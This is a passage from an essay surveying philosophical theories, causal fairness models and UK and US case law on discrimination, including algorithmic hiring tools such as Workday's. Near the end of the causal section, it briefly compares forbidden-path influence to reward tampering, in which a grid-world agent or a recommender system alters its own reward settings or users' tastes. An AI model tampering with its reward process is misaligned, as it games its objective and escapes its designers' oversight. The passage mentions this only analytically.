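Suppose the employer fires everyone under 5 ft 10 in. If he never thinks about sex, this is indirect discrimination on the explanatory reading, because a neutral rule disadvantages women more than men. If he chose the rule because he dislikes women and wanted to hide that dislike, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes it as intentional indirect discrimination. In this second case, he has women in mind when he decides on the rule, but he looks only at each person's height when he decides whom to fire.

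The employees the employer wants to be rid of are not always the ones who lose their jobs because of their sex. Suppose that every woman would have been five inches taller as a man. A woman of 5 ft 7 in loses her job because of her sex, since as a man she would have been 6 ft tall and kept it. A woman of 5 ft 2 in would have lost her job as a man too, though the employer wanted to be rid of her just as much. A woman of 5 ft 11 in keeps her job even though he wants her gone, and a short man loses his even though the employer has nothing against him.

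Eidelson's theory applies easily to the choice of the rule, because the employer counted women's sex against them. If the employer had chosen the rule innocently, Eidelson would not call it discrimination in the moral sense, though he thinks there may be good reasons to ban such rules by law. He worries that the label would otherwise apply too widely. For example, a state that failed to raise funding for middle schools would count as discriminating whenever this left marginalised pupils worse off than others.

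Alexander argues that purpose can determine what a rule really is. He imagines an official who opens the town swimming pool when white swimmers approach and closes it when black swimmers do. Opening and closing the pool are each permissible, but the real rule is that only white people may swim. Alexander thinks we need to know the official's purpose to identify that rule. Hellman replies that the pattern of openings and closings is enough. She adds that Alexander's approach would give the wrong answer about an employer who refuses to hire women because few of them want to work long hours. The employer's purpose is to find people who will work those hours, so the real rule would be about hours, and the employer would not be discriminating by sex.

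The height rule is harder for Hellman because it produces the same pattern whatever the employer's purpose. Her closest example is an employer who requires a 70-hour week, which leaves him with an almost entirely male workforce. Even if this is permissible when his only aim is productivity, Hellman agrees that it becomes wrongful if he picks this policy over equally productive ones because it keeps women out. But she denies that his intention makes the difference. In her view, the difference is that he now uses sex as a criterion for choosing a policy, which is a fact about what he *does*.

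This reply is stronger than it looks, because an employer could do the same thing unconsciously, for instance by always feeling more comfortable with policies that happen to favour men. But it changes which dependence matters. The 70-hour week affects each woman in the same way whether or not the employer chose it to keep women out, and we assumed that it was permissible when he chose it for other reasons. Choosing it to keep women out is wrong because his choice then depends on the policy's effect on women. In a causal influence diagram, he would have an instrumental control incentive over how many women he employs. Unlike the grade predictor, which has no influence over anyone's race, an employer can easily change who works for him, so discrimination can involve a wrongful incentive as well as a wrongful dependence.

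Hellman also discusses an employer who wants to keep out Burmese people and refuses to hire anyone called Berman or Burman, mistakenly believing that all Burmese people have those names. The only two Burmese applicants happen to have married men called Berman, so the plan succeeds by coincidence. Hellman denies that this policy excludes people on the basis of Burmese ancestry. But the employer chose the policy in order to exclude a group, as in the case of the 70-hour week. To treat the two cases differently, Hellman needs a further condition that the policy actually tracks membership of the group. The 70-hour week meets this condition because fewer women than men will accept the hours.

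### What dependence leaves out

Many decisions depend on a trait without wronging anyone. Hellman's example is the minimum age for driving. Age is often a protected attribute, so we can't explain why this law is harmless by saying that it uses an unprotected one. In Dinur's example, a prison warden gives different groups different clothes because their physical needs differ. This is unobjectionable, but doing the same to mark one group as inferior would be wrong.

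In *Private Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that a decision can depend on sex without even being sex discrimination. In his example, no man lives past 70 and no woman dies before she is 1,000. When a hospital can save only one of a man and a woman, it saves the man, because the woman has already lived at least 930 years longer. Between two men or two women, it saves the younger. A woman who is not saved would have been saved if she had been a man, but the doctors attach no importance to sex in itself. Lippert-Rasmussen adds that this would become sex discrimination if male dominance explained why people now believe in the hospital's policy, even if the policy happened to be just.

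So dependence alone does not make a decision wrong. Dinur (2022) argues in *Relational and Distributive Discrimination* that the decision must also violate equality, which it can do in two ways. Racial segregation at a public swimming pool treats people as inferiors even if it has no significant effect on who gets what. A healthcare policy based on wrong information about a minority's medical needs can distribute care unjustly even if it treats no one as an inferior and the policymaker has no bad aim.

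Lippert-Rasmussen's own view in *Private Discrimination* is that discrimination is bad because of the harm it causes, which counts for more when it falls on people who are already badly off. This explains why it is usually worse to exclude a marginalised group than to exclude people born under Scorpio. But it has trouble explaining what is wrong with the harmless firing, or with the many small acts that together keep a group down although each makes almost no difference. The philosopher Richard Arneson suggests that the best rule for reducing harm might forbid harmless discrimination too, because people are bad at judging case by case. Thomsen (2023) observes in *No Disrespect* that few people deny that causing harm is bad, and that defenders of other theories tend to accept harm as one of the grounds for objecting to discrimination.

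In her later work, Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people. Whether it does depends on social conventions, history and the discriminator's power over them. Firing someone for being a woman demeans her because sexists have long used that trait to keep women down at work, but firing her for the number of syllables in her surname does not. The philosopher Sophia Moreau objects that a male student can demean a female classmate by shutting her out of a study group, even if he has no power over her. Another objection concerns a tourist who unknowingly uses an insulting word abroad. If nobody is hurt and the tourist could not have known better, it is hard to see why the word's meaning alone would make using it wrong.

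Moreau thinks discrimination can fail to treat people as equals in several ways, any one of which is enough to make it wrong. It may help keep a group subordinate. It may deny people the freedom to choose where to live or work without constantly having to treat their race or sex as a drawback. Or it may deny them a good they need to be, and be seen as, full members of society. Moreau also holds that someone who unjustifiably harms a group by adopting a neutral rule can be negligent, because he gave its members' interests too little weight. An employer could therefore wrong women by adopting a height rule without thinking of them. Critics reply that Moreau has only one ground, subordination, because lost freedom and lost goods amount to wrongful discrimination only when they result from it.

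Lippert-Rasmussen (2025), in *Wrongful Discrimination*, concludes that harm, disrespect and unequal social relations each explain some standard cases of direct discrimination, but that each does less well with indirect discrimination, implicit bias and discrimination by algorithms. He calls the prospects of a single-factor theory "bleak". Munch and Steglich-Petersen (2025), in *Wrongful discrimination as biased discrimination*, still argue that all wrongful discrimination shares a flaw, namely bias, which they treat as a broader kind of mistake than a moral one. This would suit a modest dependence-based account. Wrongful decisions might all depend on something they should not, while the moral reasons for objecting to them vary from case to case.

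In that modest form, I think most of the account survives. The restaurant owner's case shows that a respectable aim is no defence, even on the motivational reading. A person can also be wronged by a bias that nobody intended. But we have to give up the claim that dependence is wrong in itself, and accept that someone's reason for choosing a neutral rule can matter. A university therefore cannot answer a rejected applicant by saying that it trained its grade predictor only for accuracy. But if the applicant shows that the prediction depended on race, she must also explain what is objectionable about that dependence to prove wrongful discrimination.

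## Which dependence on a protected attribute counts as discrimination?

One way to explain what is objectionable about a dependence is to point to the route it takes. Suppose an employer scores applicants for a programming job by a formula. Everyone starts with 50 points. A coding certificate adds 20, a hobby from a list popular with men adds 10, and the formula takes off 5 if the applicant is a woman. Being a man or a woman affects who gets the certificate (60% of men, 40% of women) and who has one of the hobbies (70% of men, 20% of women). Sex therefore reaches the score along three paths:

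sex → score

sex → hobby → score

sex → certificate → score

Men average 69 points (50 + 12 + 7) and women 55 (50 + 8 + 2 − 5). If the whole gap counts as discrimination, then the employer discriminates partly by wanting to hire people who can program. Counterfactual fairness has this consequence because it rules out any effect of sex on the score, whatever the route.

Path-specific effects divide the gap by causal path. The effect through the certificate is the change in the men's average when each man gets the certificate status he would have had as a woman but keeps his hobby and recorded sex. The average falls from 69 to 65. The effects through hobby and recorded sex are calculated the same way.

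| Path that changes | Average score | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| sex → certificate → score | 65 | −4 |
| sex → hobby → score | 64 | −5 |
| sex → score | 64 | −5 |

Path-specific fairness requires somebody to decide which of these paths are permitted. If only the certificate is a proper qualification, 10 of the 14 points are unfair. If the hobby is rugby and the job involves coaching a rugby team, the same arithmetic gives 5 unfair points, because the hobby is then a qualification too.

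The three effects add up to the full gap only because this formula is a simple sum. If the certificate were worth 20 points to a man and 10 to a woman, the effects would add up to −20 but the gap would be −18, so a modeller would also have to decide where to count the 2-point difference.

### How modellers came to sort paths

In the Berkeley admissions case, an early model for answering this question, 44% of men and 35% of women were admitted, but the gap disappeared within departments. The original analysts treated a direct effect of sex on admission as unfair and an effect through choice of department as fair. Judea Pearl later expressed this distinction in causal graphs.

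In 2017, the year Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness, Niki Kilbertus and colleagues suggested sorting paths by the variables on them. A proxy is a variable that stands in for the protected attribute, as a first name can for sex, and paths through it are suspect. A resolving variable, such as the certificate, is affected by the attribute in a way people accept as non-discriminatory, so paths through it are acceptable. Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser (2018) limited the attribute's effect along forbidden paths during training. Silvia Chiappa (2019) corrected the predictions as they were made, using a counterfactual that changes the attribute only along the unfair paths.

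Later work has dealt partly with measurement. Yongkai Wu and colleagues (2019) studied when data are enough to compute path-specific counterfactuals, and Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim (2024) developed broader methods for separating disparities by cause. With either approach, someone must still decide which variables are proxies. Postcodes, income and past arrests correlate strongly with race, yet *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* calls the definition of a racial proxy "far from obvious".

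### Unfair predictions from fair labels

A predictor learns from training labels, the recorded outcomes that it has to match. One might expect fair labels to produce a fair predictor, at least if the predictor is as good as it can be. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, prove that this is wrong. They measure how much unfairness a predictor introduces by comparing two gaps:

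introduced gap = |women's average prediction − men's average prediction| − |women's average label − men's average label|

The way training penalises errors can create such a gap. In one of their examples, 80% of male applicants have maths degrees and 20% have statistics degrees, while for women the figures are reversed. 51% of the mathematicians and 49% of the statisticians pass a hiring test, so men's and women's pass rates differ by only 1.2 percentage points. The best predictor under squared error gives every mathematician a 51% chance of passing and every statistician a 49% chance, which reproduces the 1.2-point gap. But if the predictor must output "pass" or "fail" and is scored only on the number of correct predictions, the best one passes all the mathematicians and fails all the statisticians, which widens the gap to 60 points.

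Squared error doesn't always prevent the problem. In another example, half the women and half the men on a music course have high aptitude, and 95% of the able students and 5% of the others pass the final test, regardless of sex. The predictor's only input is the result of an earlier test, passed by all the able men, 90% of the able women, and 5% of the less able students of either sex. The labels are fair, since half of each group passes the final. Yet the best predictor scores women about 4 points lower on average. Among students who fail the early test, some of the women but none of the men are able, and the predictor gives them all the same score because sex isn't one of its inputs.

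Including each student's sex among the predictor's inputs removes this gap. Ashurst and colleagues prove that this works for squared error and for any other loss under which the best prediction is the average label of people with the same inputs. If sex is one of the inputs, the average prediction for each sex equals that sex's average label, so the predictor cannot add to the gap.

The drawback is a new direct path from sex to the prediction, which is usually the first path people want to remove. Predictions for women who failed the early test rise from about 10% to 14%, but predictions for women who passed it fall from 90.5% to 90.3%, and the women who passed may well object that their sex counted against them. The gap can also return if someone uses a cut-off to turn the predictions into yes-or-no decisions.

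More generally, a graph is compatible with every optimal predictor introducing a gap if and only if some input is both useful for the prediction and statistically connected to the attribute. That condition is easy to meet, but a sizeable gap is less common. The researchers generated 1,000 random six-variable models that met the condition, and 20% had an introduced gap above 0.01 under right-or-wrong scoring.

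Their most awkward example for path-specific fairness involves human reviewers who value maths and statistics degrees equally, at 5 points each, but unfairly add 1 point for men and subtract 1 for women. A predictor trained on these scores, with only the degree as input, learns to give 5.6 for maths and 4.4 for statistics, because 80% of the mathematicians are men and 80% of the statisticians are women. Sex now affects the predicted scores through the degree, by 0.72 points, although it had no effect through the degree on the reviewers' scores. An auditor who had approved degrees as a qualification would find nothing wrong, and one who checked only the overall gap between men and women would see it shrink from 2 points to 0.72.

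The same thing can happen with fair labels. If men score higher because they have more coding experience, which the reviewers rightly value, a predictor that sees only degrees will still mark down statisticians because most of them are women. Ashurst and colleagues therefore warn that methods like Nabi and Shpitser's can move an effect from a forbidden path to a permitted one. One also has to ask how large an effect a permitted path may carry. Comparing effects in the predictions with those in the labels also helps to identify proxies, since a variable that seems harmless may be one if it carries a larger effect in the predictions.

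### What to hold fixed

These calculations assume that everyone agrees what it means to change a person's sex and leave the rest alone. Lily Hu challenges this assumption in *Sex Discrimination, Normativity, and Begging the Causal Question* (2025). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the challenge with a supervisor who fires a woman because she rejects his sexual advances. The test is whether he would have fired her if she had been a man. If he would have been just as attracted to the man, he would have made the same advances, been refused and fired him too, so the firing does not depend on her sex. If he is attracted only to women, he would have left the man alone, so the firing does depend on her sex. To choose between these comparisons, one must already know whether mistreating a woman out of sexual attraction is mistreating her because of her sex, which the test was supposed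 to establish.

A modeller can draw the case as a chain:

sex → attraction → advances → refusal → firing

The usual counterfactual changes the woman's sex and lets everything downstream respond. It holds the supervisor's orientation fixed but not his attraction to her, so by this test the firing depends on her sex. This is a good defense of the test for total dependence, but it doesn't help path-specific fairness, because someone must still decide whether the path through attraction is permitted, which is the question in dispute.

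The test for total dependence has trouble with other cases. Suppose an employer fires a man for being attracted to men. A woman who was attracted to men would have kept her job, but a woman who was attracted to her own sex would have lost it. The man is attracted both to men and to his own sex, and the verdict depends on which description the modeller turns into a variable. Hu goes further in the abstract of another article, on the philosophy site PhilPeople, arguing that in the case of race and sex the causal order itself depends on moral and political facts. One can accept the argument about the harassment case without going that far. Once people agree on which two people to compare, how often employers treat them differently is still an empirical question.

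The choice of starting point also matters when a result is overdetermined, meaning that two causes are each enough to produce it. Suppose an employer rejects anyone who is a woman or lacks a certificate. One applicant is a woman without a certificate, though she would have earned one as a man. If her sex changes along the direct path only, she becomes a man without a certificate and is still rejected. If it changes along the certificate path only, she becomes a woman with a certificate and is still rejected. Neither change alone gets her the job, although she would have got it as a man. The forbidden effect appears when we start instead with the man she would have been, who has a certificate, and change his sex along the direct path, because the employer then rejects him.

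Ashurst and colleagues' definition uses a baseline group, and would cover this case if that group were men. But no choice of baseline would make it cover a case where the applicant would have lacked the certificate even as a man. A modeller can still condemn the employer's *rule* because it keeps qualified women from being hired, but cannot show that the rule made a difference to her. Many people would still say that the employer discriminated against her.

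A perfect proxy causes a different problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary world in which every woman is under 5 ft 10 in and every man is taller. An employer who fires everyone below that height fires all the women and none of the men, even if he never considers their sex. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argue that this is a third kind of discrimination, neither direct nor indirect. On the graph, sex affects firing only through height, with no direct effect, yet the same people lose their jobs as under an open ban on women. Records of the firings could not show which path a manager had used, because they would contain no tall women or short men to compare. The path through height might even be permitted, if the employer is a fire service and firefighters really need to be that tall.

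### Is sex separable from its effects?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to the assumption of modularity behind all of these graphs. Modularity means that each arrow represents a separate mechanism that one could alter without altering the others. Path-specific effects rely on this assumption. In the Berkeley graph, it has to make sense to change the link between sex and choice of department without changing sex itself.

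Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with being Catholic. One could draw causal arrows from "Catholic" to attending Mass and to believing that the Pope is infallible, since a person can be Catholic without doing either. But if Catholicism had no Mass or papacy, it would be strange to expect "Catholic" to keep its other effects, because these things are part of what Catholicism is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call such relations constitutive rather than causal. They think the association of maths with men is similarly part of what sex means socially, and that sex discrimination is wrong because of how it acts on such meanings. On this view, a graph that isolates "sex on its own" leaves out the social meanings that people need to argue about. They would start with a diagram of what makes up the social group.

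This objection is weaker against the direct path in a piece of software, because a designer can change the entry in the "sex" column, leave every other input alone and see whether the score changes, whatever sex means in society. The objection applies much more strongly to the arrow from sex to the certificate, because that arrow describes the world outside the program.

Other modellers have replied by replacing race with something easier to vary. James Greiner and Donald Rubin (2011) study the decision-maker's perception of race, Maya Sen and Omar Wasow (2016) treat race as a bundle and look for effects of its parts, and Naftali Weinberger (2022) studies signals of race. Experimenters already do something like this. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names, and résumés with White-sounding names received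 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, think these replies don't solve the problem. They want a model in which race itself is a cause. Their analogy is a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. Nobody can change a crimson object from red to blue without also changing its shade, so "red" and "crimson" do not belong in one graph as separate causes. But they can go in two graphs, one for colours and one for shades, with a map that assigns each shade to a colour. The map works if changing the shade and then applying the map gives the same result as applying the map first and then making the corresponding change in colour.

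For race, the detailed graph contains features such as appearance, ancestry, name and education, and the map combines them into race. Race causes a rejection if changing race, by changing the features that make it up, changes the outcome. This requires different ways of changing race to have roughly the same effect. If name and neighbourhood are both among those features, and an employer reacts to names but ignores neighbourhoods, then race has no single effect on that employer's decisions.

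The proposal answers the objection that causal models cannot include a socially constructed trait, but it is less help in separating acceptable paths from discriminatory ones. If choice of department is part of what sex is, then department is no longer a step between sex and admission, and nobody can approve the path through it while forbidding the effect of sex. Whether that path exists depends on which features the modeller includes in the map. Mossé and colleagues accept that choosing the comparison takes normative judgement, and claim only that their method makes the judgement explicit.

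### Why a path is closed

People can close the same path for different reasons. *Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Cossette-Lefebvre, 2020) gives the example of literacy tests for voters in the segregated American South. Literacy could pass for a qualification, but officials used the tests to stop African Americans from voting. Hellman's reason doesn't depend on anyone's purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that an employer who selects by education may compound an earlier injustice if discrimination in schools kept some groups from qualifying. Both cases have the same graph, race → education → decision, with the same path closed, so a reader can't tell from the graph whether the qualification is a sham or a useful one that some people never had a fair chance to get.

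This weakens the unifying claim. "Forbidden-path influence" describes the result of a moral judgement about discrimination. Two people can agree on that description and still disagree about why the influence is wrong and how to correct it.

The same holds for reward tampering. In the diamond grid world, an agent that stepped once on each tile would leave exactly the settings that a visit to the user would have produced. The two routes are

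action → user → settings → reward

action → settings → reward

and they end with the same reward function. Only the designer's assumptions about how the settings ought to change make the second route tampering.

But the designer of a grid world can decide that the tiles are just part of the game, whereas an employer cannot make a hobby a qualification by declaring it one, because the applicants can dispute it. This difference shrinks when the reward process includes other people. A company might say that shaping its users' tastes is part of what its recommender system is for, and the users could reasonably reject that. Separability is also harder to establish there. A designer can flip a tile without changing anything else in the grid, but it is much less clear that one could change what a user enjoys and keep the same standard for judging the recommendations.

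## Does discrimination law look for dependence, purpose or effect?

Courts use different tests to decide which dependences count as discrimination. Some ask whether a person of another sex or race would have got the same decision. Others look at what the decision-maker was trying to achieve, or only at how the results differ across groups. The test depends on the country, the statute and the kind of defendant, so the same decision can be lawful under one test and unlawful under another.

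### A swimming pool and a school

In the 1980s, Eastleigh Borough Council in southern England let people swim free once they reached the state pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so she got in free and he had to pay. The council had nothing against men, and the Court of Appeal ruled against Mr James because the policy was meant to help pensioners. In 1990 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, reversed that decision by three votes to two. According to XpertHR's *Sex discrimination*, a summary of the ruling, the council's intention, motive and purpose were irrelevant, and the test was whether it would have treated Mr James the same way "but for" his sex.

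The council's rule did not mention sex, so the whole effect ran through an intermediate variable:

sex → pension age → price

The Lords still called this direct discrimination, because Parliament had used sex to set the pension age in the first place.

The UK Supreme Court took a similar approach in 2009 to JFS, a Jewish school in London with more applicants than places. As UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2009) recounts, the school gave priority to children whom the Office of the Chief Rabbi regarded as Jewish by birth. It turned away a boy who practised the faith and had a Jewish father, because the Office did not regard his mother as Jewish. The school's reasons were religious. But according to the UK Supreme Court's official summary, a judge must first identify the "factual criterion" that determined the decision. If that criterion is ethnic origin, it makes no difference why the school cared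 about it. Five of the nine justices held that descent from a Jewish mother was a test of ethnic origin. One of the five, Lord Phillips, conceded that there might be a defect in the law, as LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure* reports, because English law allows no defence of justification for direct discrimination. (Age discrimination is now an exception.)

British judges do look into a decision-maker's mind when nobody can tell what the criterion was, for instance when a manager passes over an applicant after an interview. But they look for what influenced the manager, and an unconscious influence is enough.

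In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court read those words as a but-for test and held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination. The majority held attraction to men fixed and compared a gay man with a woman attracted to men. Justice Alito, in dissent, held sexual orientation fixed and compared him with a woman attracted to women. The majority said that an employer who fires both the gay man and the gay woman for being gay has broken the law twice.

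The majority also dealt with employers who avoid learning a person's sex. It imagined an application form with a single box for anyone who is either Black or Catholic. An employer who rejects everyone who ticks the box discriminates by race and religion, even if he deliberately avoids finding out which applies to whom.

The but-for test has trouble with an employer who counts a woman's sex against her but would have rejected her anyway for lacking a certificate. Congress dealt with such cases in 1991 by adding that an employer breaks the law if sex was a "motivating factor" in the decision, even if other factors also motivated it. American lawyers still classify all these cases as intentional discrimination, or "disparate treatment". The employer needs no further purpose, but he must have relied on the trait deliberately. Mr James did not have to show that the council had done so.

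### "Because of" and "in spite of"

Claims under the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which binds governments, require proof of a discriminatory purpose. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police in Washington, D.C. challenged a test of verbal ability that they failed about four times as often as white applicants. The Supreme Court held that unequal results alone do not violate the Constitution. It worried that a rule based on results would threaten many taxes, welfare programmes and licences that weigh more heavily on poor people, and therefore on the average Black person.

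Three years later the court explained what it meant by purpose. Massachusetts gave military veterans a lifetime preference for civil service jobs, and over 98% of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney, who was not a veteran, got the second-highest score in an examination for one post, but the preference moved her down to sixth, behind five male veterans. The legislators obviously knew that the law would keep women out of good jobs, but in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the court held that this knowledge was not enough. Feeney had to show that the legislators had chosen the law at least partly "because of" its effect on women, and not merely "in spite of" it.

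This is very close to the line between an instrumental aim and a side effect. The law had two results:

preference → jobs for veterans → legislators' goal

preference → fewer women in good jobs

Excluding women did not help the legislators achieve anything they were trying to achieve. The law would have served its goal just as well if half the veterans had been women. In an influence diagram, no arrow would run from the number of women in good jobs to the legislators' goal, so the legislators would have no instrumental control incentive over that number.

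In *Garza v. County of Los Angeles* (1990), a federal appeals court found that county supervisors had discriminated by splitting a Hispanic population among several electoral districts to keep their own seats. They could have done this without disliking anyone. Judge Alex Kozinski, who agreed with the main finding, compared them to a white homeowner who has no ill feeling towards minorities but joins a pact not to sell to them because he fears for the value of his house. Kozinski wrote that the homeowner discriminates intentionally because he acts in order to keep minorities out.

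One branch of discrimination law is therefore already close to an incentive-based account, so the contrast between discrimination as dependence and tampering as incentive is too simple. The match is not exact, because an incentive is a fact about what would serve a goal, whereas *Feeney* concerns people's actual reasons. *Feeney* would cover legislators who excluded women out of spite, even if they gained nothing else by it. If legislators instead benefited from an exclusion without noticing, they would have an incentive but no discriminatory purpose.

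Reasons are also hard to prove. Judges usually infer them from a law's history, departures from normal procedure and the size of the law's effect. In *Feeney*, the majority required Feeney to prove that sex played a part in the state's choice. Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in dissent that when a law's effect on women is so severe and foreseeable, the state should have to prove that sex played no part.

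### Disadvantage that nobody aimed at

American employment law also has a test that doesn't require a discriminatory purpose. The Duke Power Company in North Carolina had openly kept Black workers in its lowest-paid department. On the day in 1965 when Title VII took effect, it added two aptitude tests to an existing high school diploma requirement for its better jobs. According to the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The lower courts found no intention to discriminate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a unanimous Supreme Court held that the requirements were still unlawful, because Congress had been concerned with the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives. Employees without diplomas were already doing the better jobs satisfactorily, so the company couldn't show that the diploma requirement measured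 the ability to do them.

Lawyers call this kind of liability disparate impact. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* explains that it began with *Griggs* and that Congress added it to Title VII in 1991. Under the amended statute, the claimant first proves that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the claimant can win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

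UK and EU law covers similar cases under the heading of indirect discrimination. A rule that looks neutral but puts people who share a trait at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can justify it as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. The employer's aim therefore matters here too, as a defence.

The justification defence lets an employer argue that a causal path is acceptable. Duke Power's diploma requirement created the path race → diploma → job, and the company lost because it could not show that the diploma was a real qualification. An employer hiring surgeons could easily justify requiring a medical degree, even if access to medical school is unequal.

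In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that claimants don't have to explain why a test puts their group at a disadvantage. Civil servants had challenged a test that they had to pass for promotion. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed it at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The ruling helps people challenging software whose workings are secret or too complicated to follow, since they may be able to show a difference in results without knowing what causes it.

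### One hiring tool under three tests

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has depression and anxiety. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that use screening software from Workday and was turned down every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Nobody has pointed to a person at Workday who wanted to keep out Black, older or disabled applicants. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024) which of his claims could go ahead on the facts he alleged.

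Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination failed. He argued that Workday knew about the effects of its tools, but Lin followed earlier rulings that being "merely aware" of a policy's adverse effects is not the same as intending them. *Feeney* draws the same distinction, though she did not cite it. On this test, a company that discovers its software rejects more Black applicants, and keeps selling it because it is popular, has not intentionally discriminated. Lin left room for Mobley to revive the claims if he finds evidence of intent.

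Mobley's disparate impact claims survived. He had identified a practice, the use of algorithms to screen applicants, and alleged that the algorithms learned from biased data and relied on personality tests that people with depression tend to do badly on. Lin thought his rejection by so many employers in different industries made it plausible that the common factor was Workday's software and not his qualifications.

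The dependence test is harder to apply, partly because nobody outside Workday has shown how the software works. Mobley's applications listed his degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, and his graduation year, 1995. Lin accepted that the tools could plausibly have inferred his race and age from such details. One could resubmit the application with a later graduation year and see whether the result changed. According to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, an applicant to the tutoring company iTutorGroup applied twice with different birth dates and got an interview only as the younger candidate. The EEOC sued, alleging that the company had programmed its software to reject women over 55 and men over 60, and the company settled in 2023.

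If Workday's result changed, Mobley would know that it depended on the graduation year. American law would still distinguish that from dependence on age. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), a company fired a 62-year-old a few weeks before his pension rights would have become secure. The Supreme Court held that acting on years of service is not in itself acting on age, even though the two usually rise together. It left open a claim against an employer who targets people near their pensions because he assumes they are old. In such a claim, the employer's purpose in using the proxy would matter, even though the statute's words are "because of".

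Lin also had to decide whose purpose would count. At the hearing she described a supplier who knows that its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, while the employers who use it do not. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know to be liable for intentional discrimination, so if the supplier were not liable either, nobody would be. Lin ruled that a supplier can be liable as the employers' agent when they delegate the job of rejecting applicants to it. The maker of a spreadsheet program would not be liable, even if an employer used the program to filter out everyone over forty, because the program is not involved in choosing whom to hire.

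Workday denies the allegations. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its technology looks at qualifications and not at protected traits such as race or age. If true, this would be a good answer to a charge that the software uses race as an input, but not to a claim under *Griggs*, because Duke Power's tests did not use race either.

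### Can an algorithm discriminate directly?

Most lawyers treat biased algorithms as indirect discrimination, which an employer can try to justify. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2022), in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that this is sometimes a mistake. Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool that had learned from past applications, mostly from men, to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. The college rule disadvantages only women. On the reasoning in *James*, it should therefore count as direct discrimination, which the employer could not justify, even though no programmer wanted this and the word "sex" appears nowhere in the code.

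European courts treat firing someone for being pregnant as direct sex discrimination because it can only happen to women, even though most women at work are not pregnant. This suggests an answer to the objection that, because most women did not attend those colleges, the tool was responding to the college and not to sex.

The argument is much weaker for a postcode or a gap in employment, which people of every group can have. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to EU law and proposes two conditions: the proxy must be inextricably linked to the trait, and the model must actually use it. A model may also build such a proxy internally from many inputs, each only loosely related to sex, so checking the inputs one at a time could miss it. Judges will have to decide how close the link must be. If they require a very close link, most hiring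 software would remain under the rules on indirect discrimination.

Campbell and Smith (2022) argue in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination* that direct discrimination means treating someone adversely while regarding her protected trait as a factor in favour of doing so. An employer who trusts a score without knowing that it penalises women's colleges would not fit this description, and it is doubtful that software regards anything as a reason. But the account seems hard to reconcile with *James*, since the council did not think that being a man was a reason to charge anyone. *Automated management digital discrimination and the Equality Act 2010* argues that the UK's existing rules on direct and indirect discrimination can together deal with most of the problem of automated discrimination, though it notes that no court had yet tested this.

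The classification also affects what a designer may do to repair a biased model. In the music course example from Ashurst and colleagues, giving the predictor each student's sex removed the average gap between men and women. But among students who passed the early test, the predictor gave women a 90.3% chance of passing the final, and the same calculation gives men 90.7%. A college that admitted only students with a predicted chance above 90.5% would accept a man who passed the early test and reject a woman with the same result. The repair looks like direct discrimination under *James*, even though it would satisfy someone who compares group averages.

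American law contains the same conflict. Since 1991, Title VII has banned employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that this was disparate treatment, and that a city may throw out results for this reason only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

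### US federal policy in late 2026

President Donald Trump gave this conflict as a reason to abandon disparate impact. Executive Order 14281, signed on April 23, 2025 and published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), argues that the threat of liability all but forces businesses to consider race, and so violates the Constitution's promise of equal treatment. *Ricci* gives some support to this worry. But the order also says that unequal outcomes create a near-insurmountable presumption of discrimination, which overstates Title VII, because the claimant has to prove causation and the employer can defend the practice. *Trump's Executive Order*, from the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, accuses the president of fundamentally misunderstanding the law.

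In the order, Trump told all agencies to give disparate impact low priority in enforcement, to review pending cases and existing court settlements, and to consider whether federal law overrides state laws of the same kind. Agencies have since gone a long way:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | The EEOC tells staff to close complaints based on disparate impact alone |
| December 2025 | The Justice Department removes disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal money |
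| July 2026 | The Education Department rescinds its own disparate impact rule |
| July 2026 | The EEOC votes 2–1 to propose that employers no longer report the race and sex of their workers |
| August 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission gives up disparate impact cases |
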